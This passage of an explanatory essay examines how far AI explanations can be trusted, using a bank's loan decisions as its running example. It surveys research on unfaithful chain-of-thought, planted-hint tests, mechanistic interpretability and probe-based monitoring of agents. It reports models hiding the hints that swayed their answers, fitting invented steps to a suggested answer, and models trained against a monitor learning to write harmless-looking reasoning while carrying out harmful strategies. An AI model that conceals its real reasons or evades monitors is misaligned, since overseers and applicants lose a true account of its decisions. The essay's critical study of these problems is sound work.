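The model generates that reply the way it generates any other text, and nothing in the process requires the reply to match the calculation behind the recommendation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers traced the way the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table, which matched "something near 36" with "something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That method does give 95, so anyone who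 checked the explanation would have found nothing wrong.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer because the model works from everything written so far, and breaking a problem into steps often improves the result. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, compares such reasoning to what a tutor might say to a student, which helps explain why people accept it without question. Some products show only a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out an important sentence.

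Citations usually come from a search. Software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model then names its sources. Tatsat and Shater (2025), analysts at the British bank Barclays, tried this in *Beyond the Black Box* with a question about Form 8-K, which American companies file to report important events. Without the search, the model answered that companies typically have four business days to file. With the search, it gave the same deadline for most events, added details about particular items and cited a Securities and Exchange Commission rule by number. *Beyond the Black Box* presents the second answer as more reliable, partly because of the citation. The citation makes the answer easier to check, but someone still has to read the rule to see whether it supports each sentence, and one question can't show how often a cited source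 supports the model's answer.

Even an accurate citation may not explain a decision. If the bank's model cites a clause in the lending policy that caps debt ratios at 40 percent, the officer can confirm that the clause exists and applies. The clause would justify the refusal, in Miller's sense of giving reasons why it is a good decision. But the model might have refused because of something in the applicant's covering letter.

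Some researchers analyse the network itself by studying the numbers it computes between input and output. They look for patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as debt, and sometimes alter a pattern to see whether the output changes. This is the only one of the four approaches that examines the calculation directly, but the findings are about parts of a network and usually take an expert to interpret.

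| Output | What produces it | What it can show | What a business reader may take it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to "why?" | The model, after the decision | A reason that staff can check against the file | The model's actual reason |
| Reasoning text, or a summary of it | The model, before the answer; the product may shorten it | Steps that may have influenced the answer, and sometimes signs of trouble | A full record of the model's thinking |
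| Citation | Usually a document search, plus the model's own text | Where to check a statement | Proof that the statement is true, or the reason for the decision |
| Analysis of internals | Researchers with separate tools | Which internal patterns accompany an output or affect it | A readout of the model's thoughts |

### Planting a hint

Nobody has a full record of a language model's calculation to compare with its reasoning text. So researchers change something in the input, check whether the answer changes, and then check whether the reasoning text mentions what they changed.

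The bank could run this test itself by taking 100 applications that the model approves, adding the line "The branch manager expects a refusal" to each, and running the model again. Suppose the model now refuses 20 of them. The added line probably caused most of these refusals, but the testers should rerun some unaltered applications, because a model can give different answers on different runs. If the reasoning text mentions the manager in five of the 20 cases, the disclosure rate is 25 percent. In the other 15, the loan officer reads about debt ratios and late payments and cannot tell that the manager's expectation changed the decision. The 80 applications that the model still approved don't count towards the rate, because the line didn't change the result.

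The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after some worked examples, and arranged the examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose that position for the new question too, and wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers without ever mentioning the order of the options. According to Barez and colleagues, biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent on a set of tasks.

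*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar test on models trained to reason at length. When a planted hint changed the answer, the reasoning text mentioned the hint about 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem given with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation in several steps that included some invented arithmetic and ended in 4.

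These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 39 percent of the time in one study and 59 percent in another, by Chua and Evans. They found a rate of 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company without the same training in reasoning. But *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of downloadable reasoning models, points out that Chua and Evans used only one kind of hint, an appeal to someone's opinion, and one set of exam questions. A bank can't tell from either figure for DeepSeek-R1 how often its own model would leave out an influence on a loan decision. Both DeepSeek models are also nearly two years old, so the rates may not hold for the models a bank would buy at the end of 2026.

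Researchers can also catch unfaithful reasoning without giving the model a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For example, the bank could ask whether applicant A is a safer borrower than applicant B, and then whether B is safer than A. If the model answers yes both times, stressing income in one case and payment history in the other, it has probably fitted its reasons to the answer. In the paper's tests, models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

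Another test alters the reasoning text instead of the question. Researchers cut the text short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, then check whether the answer changes. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model working out the square root of 144 still answered 12 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12", so the answer did not depend on that step. This test shows whether the stated reasons affected the answer, while a planted hint shows whether an unstated one did. The bank's model could pass this test and fail the hint test if the debt ratio it cited and the manager's expectation it left out both affected the refusal.

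### Is reasoning text an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not enough to make a model interpretable. They call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on those steps, and the steps include every relevant factor that influenced the answer.

Besides planted hints, they cite a model that was working out the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres. It wrongly calculated the long side as 16, then used the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the change. It reached the right answer of 30, but someone who followed the written steps would have got 33. They also cite experiments in which models did better on certain problems when they could produce meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Some of the benefit of reasoning text may therefore come from the extra computation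 rather than the meaning of the words.

The likely cause, they write, is that a network carries out many calculations in parallel, while a text presents steps one at a time. The text can describe only some of what happened. A network may also have several routes to the same answer. They acknowledge that the evidence for this account comes mainly from smaller models.

They also found that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to make a model interpretable. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27), although these groups are small. Under this usage, a model can become "interpretable" just by writing more text, which would never be enough under Rudin's definition.

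In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful, though any short text about a huge parallel calculation has to leave things out. They applied other measures of faithfulness to reasoning that had failed the hint test, and for some models more than half of it passed. When they let models generate more text, the models mentioned the hint more often, up to 90 percent of the time in some settings. They don't conclude that reasoning text is always faithful, and they recommend using several kinds of test.

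They are right that an omission isn't a false statement, but how much this helps the bank depends on what the text omits. Nobody needs an account of every multiplication, but if the manager's expectation decided the outcome, a paragraph about late payments would mislead the applicant even if every sentence in it was true. It would also be hard to reconcile with the European requirement to explain the principles "actually applied".

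Another reply is that reasoning text can be useful without recording the calculation. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that recognises a disease because the case resembles its training examples, but explains the diagnosis with textbook medicine. A doctor can still check the textbook argument against the patient. Barez and colleagues accept this benefit, but warn that doctors may trust the model too much and that a tidy argument can hide a bias. The bank has less to gain from such text, because its officer can't check a prediction about repayment.

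Reasoning text can also serve as a warning, because a person or a second program can read it and step in before the model acts. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) reports that such monitoring appears highly useful in some settings and unreliable in others, with no clear account of when it will work. It collects examples from leading systems in which the visible reasoning diverged from the answer or action that followed. The study also trained models to keep as much information as possible about their output in the reasoning text, without telling them which behaviour a monitor would look for. This made their behaviour easier to predict on three safety benchmarks.

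Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. Barez and colleagues summarise work in which Baker and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that a monitor approved of. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies. A bank that trained its model until the reasoning satisfied the auditors would run the same risk.

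In practice, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. If the reasoning text contains the sentence "the manager wants a refusal", the bank has good grounds to investigate. The bank learns much less from the absence of such a sentence, because the models in these experiments often left such things out.

### What AI laboratories mean by "interpretability"

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes interpretability as "understanding the inner workings of AI systems" and compares the goal to an MRI scan that would reveal what a model is doing. For example, Anthropic's researchers traced what happens when a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. A pattern for "Dallas" activates one for "Texas", which combines with one for "capital" to activate "Austin".

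Researchers call such patterns features, but bankers and data scientists use that word for a model's inputs, such as income or debt ratio. A feature in Amodei's sense is something the network has learned to represent. Anthropic found more than 30 million in one medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. A bank employee who reads that researchers have "identified the features behind a decision" could easily expect a list of inputs like the one SHAP produces.

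The usual name for this research is mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 while at OpenAI. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from saliency maps, which highlight influential parts of an image. Much of industry was adopting that kind of explanation, even as doubts about saliency maps were growing.

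The term "mechanistic interpretability" soon took on several meanings. In the strictest use that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, researchers must identify the causes inside a network that turn an input into an output. Their example is a model that sees "ABABA" and predicts "B". One part of the network finds an earlier "A", and another looks at what came after it. A looser use covers any study of a network's internals, whether or not it establishes causes. Some people apply the term to whatever a particular research community publishes, and others apply it to all AI interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe think that money and prestige have encouraged people outside the original community to adopt the label.

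The difference between the strict and loose uses matters to anyone who wants an explanation. Suppose researchers find a pattern in the bank's model that becomes active whenever an application mentions debt. The pattern may not have contributed to the refusal. To show that it did, they would have to suppress it and see whether the model still refuses the application.

Even among people who study language models, "interpretability" covers more than mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, and treats mechanistic work as one approach. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists four kinds of interpretability, including one that attributes a result to the inputs, as SHAP does. A supplier could therefore cite an AI textbook to support either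 meaning.

Amodei connects the laboratory's meaning with the commercial one. He describes models' opacity as a legal obstacle in mortgage lending, where decisions must be "explainable", and says Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially in industries where explanations are especially valuable. But American lenders have to give an applicant the specific principal reasons for a refusal, and a map of a billion concepts doesn't provide those reasons. Research on models' internals could still help a lender check that the reasons in its letter are the real ones, which is otherwise very hard with a language model.

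Researchers also disagree about whether individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, can be understood. In April 2025 Amodei described the vast majority of them as an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. By October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped to develop that view, was arguing that most neurons are readable. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes this. A bank that told its regulator what a neuron in its model means would be relying on science that leading researchers still disagree about.

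### The Barclays papers

The laboratories' meaning of "interpretability" has reached banking. In a 2025 paper, Tatsat and Shater, two analysts at Barclays, group SHAP, LIME and mechanistic interpretability together as interpretability methods. They recommend mechanistic interpretability as a way to see the underlying computations that feature scores miss, and particularly emphasize meeting regulators' interpretability requirements. They add that their views are not necessarily those of Barclays. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024), which discusses applications in financial services, had already called mechanistic interpretability "an important explanation technique".

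In one of the 2025 experiments, Tatsat and Shater looked for bias in text about loans. They picked out internal features that became active when a model read biased sentences, and defined a "bias ratio" as the share of all active features that came from this group. They tried it on five short texts.

| Text | Bias ratio | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a single mother with irregular income a high-risk loan | 0.41 | Flagged |
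| Claims that men of a certain age repay more responsibly than women | 0.40 | Flagged |
| Refuses a loan because of default rates among female entrepreneurs | 0.36 | Flagged |
| Recommends approval for a stable job and good credit score | 0.28 | Approved |
| Mentions only income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.25 | Approved |

The ratio put these texts in a sensible order, but it is easy to misread. A neutral sentence about income and debt scored 0.25, so the number can't mean that a quarter of the sentence is biased. "Approved" means that the text passed the filter, not that anyone got a loan. Because the ratio measures only language, a model that refused women more often could pass every time if it always wrote about income and debt.

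A sequel, Tatsat and Shater's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), is about agents, which are language models that can call outside software tools, for instance to look up a price or place a trade. Just before an agent acts, Tatsat and Shater read the activity in several layers of its network and break it down into features. Two simple classifiers, called probes, then estimate whether the next step needs a tool and whether the action is low, medium or high risk. Tatsat and Shater tested this with public data on two models that anyone can download, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B.

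The probe for tool need was right 75.3 percent of the time on GPT-OSS and 71.4 percent on Gemma, while always giving the more common answer would have been right about 51 percent of the time. The risk probe was right 90.3 percent of the time on GPT-OSS, but 876 of the 987 actions in that test were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have been right 88.8 percent of the time. The probe's main advantage is that it identified 49 of the 69 high-risk actions, while always answering "low" would have identified none. It rated 17 of the other 20 as low-risk.

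Trade press coverage went further than the paper and described the work in several different ways within a week. Risk.net's *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) introduces it as a research setup that "reads the mind" of agents. Four days later, Risk.net released a podcast with the two analysts, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026). Its one-line description refers to "monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability".

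"Monitoring" is the most accurate of these. The analysts trained the tool-need probe on the correct next step recorded in the data, not on what the agent was about to do. In 343 cases in one test, the agent skipped a tool it needed, and the probe signalled the need in about 258 of them. That signal is useful because it could prompt someone to step in, but a probe that read the agent's intentions should have predicted instead that the agent would skip the tool.

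When Tatsat and Shater removed the ten most important features from the GPT-OSS probe's input, the probe's verdict changed in four of ten cases. They caution that this is evidence about the monitor, and that showing what causes the agent's actions would take further experiments. Their work would not yet count as mechanistic interpretability under the strict definition that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe, though it easily meets the loose one.

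Simpler probes that read the raw activity without breaking it into features were more accurate on the main test data. The analysts prefer the features because staff can inspect them during an audit. A language model wrote short labels for a small number of the features, based on examples of text that activate them. The leading features for tool need on GPT-OSS included "numbers and numerical data", and those for risk included "password generation / programming" and "motivation / overcoming challenges". An auditor can see why passwords might signal a risky action, but would have to guess how motivation relates to risk.

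A bank could use such a monitor to hold suspicious payments until an employee has reviewed them. If the bank then told regulators that its AI was "explainable", they might expect it to be able to tell borrowers why they were refused loans. The probes produce a probability and a list of mostly unlabelled features, and the bank could not use either to tell a borrower which facts led to a refusal.

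## What would make explanations harder to misread?

Explanations would probably be harder to misread if companies said exactly what each one covers and tested what readers conclude from it. Shared definitions would mainly help people who write contracts and research papers, and simpler models would help wherever they can do the job. The evidence for all these remedies is thin because researchers have argued for them far more often than they have tested them.

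### Agreeing on definitions

Most of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed thought the field needed common definitions. A data scientist at a large delivery company said that for tools that can affect people's lives, an actual definition "certainly helps in making sure we are making it the right way". Interviewees from industry also struggled to work out what new rules such as the EU's AI Act required, and wanted precise requirements they could check a method against. The case for common definitions is strongest in contracts, where a bank and its supplier could otherwise expect different products.

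The main objection to a common definition is that official definitions already exist and conflict, and new ones tend to add to the confusion. Saeed and Omlin quoted three incompatible definitions and then proposed their own. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, concludes that interpretability answers "why?" about an output and explainability answers "how?" about a model's internal procedures. This is close to NIST's usage and roughly the reverse of what most of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees said. The same part of the review cites earlier work that links interpretability to a system's workings and explainability to the reasons for its decisions. Many of the people who want a common definition would have to give up the one they use now.

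A loan officer would still not know what a score of −0.31 measures even if everyone agreed on what "explainability" means. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that definitions are missing at three levels: what an explanation is, what a particular type of explanation is, and what its settings mean. LIME users, for example, must choose the size of a neighbourhood, but nobody has specified what that choice should control in the explanation. Defining the type and the settings would probably prevent more misreading than defining explanation in general, and a company can do it without waiting for the whole field. Afroogh and colleagues' 2026 paper similarly defines its terms in a glossary without trying to settle them for everyone else.

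### Using interpretable models

Rudin wants organisations to use models that people can follow directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black boxes. She rejects the usual objection that such models are less accurate, calling it a myth at least for tables of data with meaningful features, which would include most loan applications.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret formula with more than 130 factors that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of false positives and similar rates of false negatives.

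Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant could check the three rules against the court file in a minute.

People who understand a model can also improve it. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on the same data. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results and finding and correcting problems in the data.

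Rudin suggests two possible rules. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which Rudin co-wrote, would require the company that wants to use a black box to prove that no such model exists. The weaker rule would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. If the bank's several hundred trees classified 84 percent of past borrowers correctly and the best scoring table classified 83 percent correctly, the bank would know that it was giving up a model anyone can follow for one percentage point of accuracy.

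Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take a lot of computing and subject knowledge to build, and that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. She also warns that companies that charge for each prediction could lose most of their profits, and that a rule that applied too broadly might discourage them from working on useful problems. Secrecy can also be an obstacle. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS indicates that people could follow its formula if the company published it.

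The harder objection is that some tasks have no suitable interpretable model. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016), by the researchers who introduced LIME, argues that using only interpretable models reduces flexibility, accuracy and usability. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees, who work with text, also said that such models often perform worse. They found this especially difficult in medicine and law, where they needed both high performance and explanations. Rudin's strongest evidence concerns tabular data, so both sides may be right about their own kind of problem.

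Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible but say that large language models have no known interpretable design. A scoring table could replace the bank's trees but not a language model that reads covering letters. The bank could still decide not to use a language model to choose who gets a loan.

An interpretable model removes the risk of an unfaithful explanation, but people can still misread the model. Many of Xuan and colleagues' participants misread a small decision tree or an equation.

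Afroogh and colleagues distrust post-hoc explanations as much as Rudin does, but they say only that simple models "could be preferred" where they perform adequately. For other systems, they mainly recommend that experts in the subject test the outputs and certify the performance, so that users can rely on the system without understanding it. They compare this with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have prescribed safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works.

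The comparison suits a medical diagnosis that a later test can confirm, but it suits lending less well. A bank learns whether the people it approved repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. Certification also wouldn't give a refused applicant the reasons that the law requires. Afroogh and colleagues warn that expert panels may be biased, delay the introduction of useful systems, or come under the control of powerful interests.

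### Replacing the words with specific claims

*The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) begins with an imaginary researcher who says that doctors won't accept a neural network's diagnosis and therefore "need interpretable models". Lipton asks what the doctors won't accept, what they want instead, and whether anyone could provide it. For example, no explanation method could satisfy borrowers who insisted that lending software must understand what a loan is.

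Lipton then asks whether a linear model is interpretable. The model is simple, and a post-hoc method might even explain its outputs in words, but it doesn't show what causes outcomes in the world. Human decision-makers, by contrast, can explain how the world works, but their brains are not simple. Lipton concludes that researchers "must move past the word interpretable" and decide which of its meanings matter.

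Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. On this view, treating the lack of interpretability as the problem mistakes one possible solution for the problem itself. A bank, for example, may need checks that the word "explainable" doesn't describe. If it is worried about discrimination, it can compare refusals and errors across groups of applicants without explaining individual predictions. If it is worried about its refusal letters, it needs to check that the reasons in them are the ones the model used.

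Rudin gives a case in which the word "explanation" may have caused real harm. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model that approximated COMPAS and included race, then accused COMPAS itself of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not depend on race, except through race's correlation with other factors, and that ProPublica should not have treated its model as an explanation. Readers might be less likely to assume that the model used the same factors as COMPAS if it were called a "summary of predictions", the name Rudin prefers. The summary could still reveal a difference between racial groups that deserved investigation.

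The most practical version of this proposal is a checklist that Moshkovitz and colleagues wrote for research papers. Its points also work for a product. The last column of the table applies them to a company selling the bank a credit model with feature scores.

| Point | What a paper should have | Common failure | Question for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A precise objective that suits the use and the audience | A circular or undefined goal | What do the scores measure, and who are they for? |
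| Falsifiable claims | A claim that an experiment could refute | A claim without evidence | What result would prove you wrong? |
| Faithfulness | A test that matches the stated objective | A picture offered as proof | Who compared the scores with the model, and how? |
| Application | A concrete real-world use | A vague claim such as "helps trust" | What can a loan officer do with the scores? |
| Evaluation in context | A test with users in the intended setting | Only automated measurements | Do loan officers make better decisions with them? |

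Moshkovitz and colleagues concede that perhaps no single paper meets all five standards, although researchers have met each one separately. They also answer three objections to spending more effort on goals and tests and less on new methods. One objection, from some researchers, is that the existing methods are too flawed to build on. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they want clear goals and tests that future methods would have to meet, not more theorems about the existing ones.

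Others say that new methods produce useful results sooner. The reply is that careful foundations produce more benefit in the long run. That is reasonable but mostly an assertion, and 26 of the 34 people in the paper's own survey said current methods had helped them at least moderately. The last objection is that deep learning also succeeded before anyone had a good theory of it. The reply to this is stronger. Deep learning researchers could see their predictions improving on shared tests, whereas people who develop explanation methods have no comparable measure of progress.

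The familiar words are hard to abandon, mainly because lawmakers, buyers and people searching online need short names. Substitutes can also be just as confusing. Afroogh and colleagues want to rename the analysis of models "Model-Centered Interpretability", which keeps the disputed word. Sheh and Monteath propose describing explanations by depth and scope. Depth is whether an explanation covers only how the model used its inputs or also how training produced the model. Scope is whether it justifies particular decisions or teaches something more general. These distinctions are useful, but the paper swaps the two labels when it applies them to legal compliance.

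Nobody seems to have tested whether readers make fewer mistakes when a company replaces "explainable" with a specific claim. But a specific claim has an advantage even if readers are careless, because somebody can prove it false.

### Stating limits and testing readers

Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, propose that every explanation method come with a document describing what the method can and can't do. Their template has 36 points under five headings. The functional points cover what the method applies to and what it assumes, for instance that features are independent. The operational points include the intended audience and the knowledge it needs. The usability points include soundness, meaning how closely the explanation agrees with the model. The safety points cover whether the method gives the same explanation when run again and what it reveals about private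 data. The validation points cover any studies with users.

Sokol and Flach address a common misreading when they note that "most explanations are not of a causal nature" and want developers to tell users so. A counterfactual explanation might correctly show that closing one account would change the model's decision about an applicant, but this doesn't show that closing accounts makes people more likely to repay.

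They compare the sheets to nutrition labels, which let shoppers compare foods because every label has the same layout. They published an example sheet for LIME, and argue that LIME's developers might have avoided some of its problems with instability with such a list.

Sokol and Flach admit that completing a sheet takes a lot of work. A company could also describe its own product generously, although anyone familiar with a method can write a sheet for it. A bigger problem for preventing misreading is that the sheet describes a method and mostly serves engineers and auditors. A loan officer looking at a chart would probably never open it, so the method's most important limits need to appear next to the scores.

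Moving the warning may not be enough, because readers can ignore it. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) studies explanations that people are tempted to use for questions outside their scope. Its online experiment compares two remedies: stating the explanation's scope, and also directing people to a different explanation that does answer their question. The researchers chose these remedies after an interview study in which giving people the appropriate explanation didn't reliably correct their reading of the original. If that is typical, a bank that adds a counterfactual below a misleading list of feature scores also has to say what the scores leave out.

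Adding text can make a chart seem much clearer. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes software that uses an OpenAI language model to write explanations for SHAP charts. Lay readers' average rating for clarity was 1.55 with the chart alone, 2.64 with a generic explanation and 3.28 with one written for the context. Doctors gave high ratings throughout and preferred short explanations. The experiment was preliminary, and it measured how clear people found the explanations, not whether they understood them correctly. A fluent paragraph could make an unsupported conclusion more convincing. The evidence for redesigning the charts themselves is somewhat better, because charts with explicit values improved comprehension in the experiment on biased models described earlier.

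Training that consists of a document people read once seems unlikely to be enough. In their 2020 exercise, Kaur and colleagues gave a printed tutorial to data scientists, who still missed most of the faults. Afroogh and colleagues recommend interrupting users instead, for example by making them answer "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" before they accept it. This could help a loan officer who would otherwise accept the recommendation without thinking about it, but it takes time on every application, and people may learn to type the same answer each time.

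A company can find out whether an addition to its explanations works by asking readers. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts considered what explanations people need under the GDPR. Some called a SHAP chart "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", and two thought such charts could mislead people, although another said they made the model understandable. One expert said customers could contest a decision even if they didn't understand the explanation. A company that showed its charts to a few such people before release would learn that some readers needed words or examples.

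Asking people whether they like an explanation isn't enough, because they can like one they have misunderstood. A bank could show its loan refusal letter to people similar to its applicants and ask some questions that the letter answers and some that it doesn't. If the letter contains only feature scores, the correct answer to "Would a debt ratio of 40 percent have led to approval?" is "cannot tell". If most readers answer yes or no, the bank should rewrite the letter and test it again with new readers.

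For staff who make decisions, the test should also include some cases without an explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses this design to compare versions of Shapley scores. It measures analysts' accuracy, confidence and time on cases with and without explanations, while keeping the screen layout the same. This design can detect explanations that make analysts more confident but no more accurate, which satisfaction surveys would miss.

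Such tests cost money, and their results apply only to the kinds of readers and tasks tested. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest supplementing them with cheaper automated measurements, once researchers have shown that the measurements predict how well people do a particular task. Companies might also resist publishing a test that their explanations failed, but a buyer can still ask for the results.

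### A claim that a buyer can check

Suppose a supplier tells the bank, "Our credit model is explainable." Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend stating what an explanation explains and to whom, but a buyer also needs to know how the supplier produced and tested it. With invented figures, the supplier could write this instead:

> For every application that version 3 of our credit model refuses, the software shows the bank's loan officers a score for each of the model's four inputs. The scores divide up the difference between the applicant's predicted probability of repayment and the average prediction for a reference group of 1,000 applications, chosen at random from those the bank received in 2025. We calculate the scores from the credit model itself, not a surrogate, using interventional SHAP and averaging over all 24 orders of the inputs. An outside auditor recalculated the scores for 500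 refusals and found no difference larger than 0.001. When we repeated the calculation with 20 other reference groups from the same year, the input with the lowest score stayed the same for 96 percent of refusals. The scores do not show what change would lead to approval, what causes people to default, or whether the model is accurate or fair. We asked 60 loan officers whether they could tell from the scores if a lower debt ratio would have led to approval, and 52 correctly answered no.

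The bank can check most of this. If the average prediction for the reference group is 0.80 and the refused applicant's is 0.30, the scores should add up to −0.50, as they do in the original list (−0.31 − 0.22 − 0.09 + 0.12). But many wrong lists would have the same total. The auditor's recalculation is the more important test because it shows that the scores match their definition for this model. The bank could repeat the recalculation if the contract gave it access to the model and the reference group.

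The 20 extra reference groups are needed because the scores depend partly on which applications the software happens to select. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) recommends reporting how explanations vary across repeated calculations, and argues against presenting a single SHAP run as "the" explanation. It leaves open how to communicate this variation to non-experts. The supplier's 96 percent figure is one attempt, and the bank would have to test whether its loan officers understood it.

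The claim covers only loan officers. If the bank wanted to send the scores to applicants, it would have to test them with applicants first. Anyone who asked what to change would need a separate counterfactual explanation.

If the bank used its scoring table instead, the supplier's explanation could be much shorter: "This table is the whole model, and the bank approves anyone with 60 points or more." The bank could check that claim by adding up the points on past applications and comparing the totals with its decisions.
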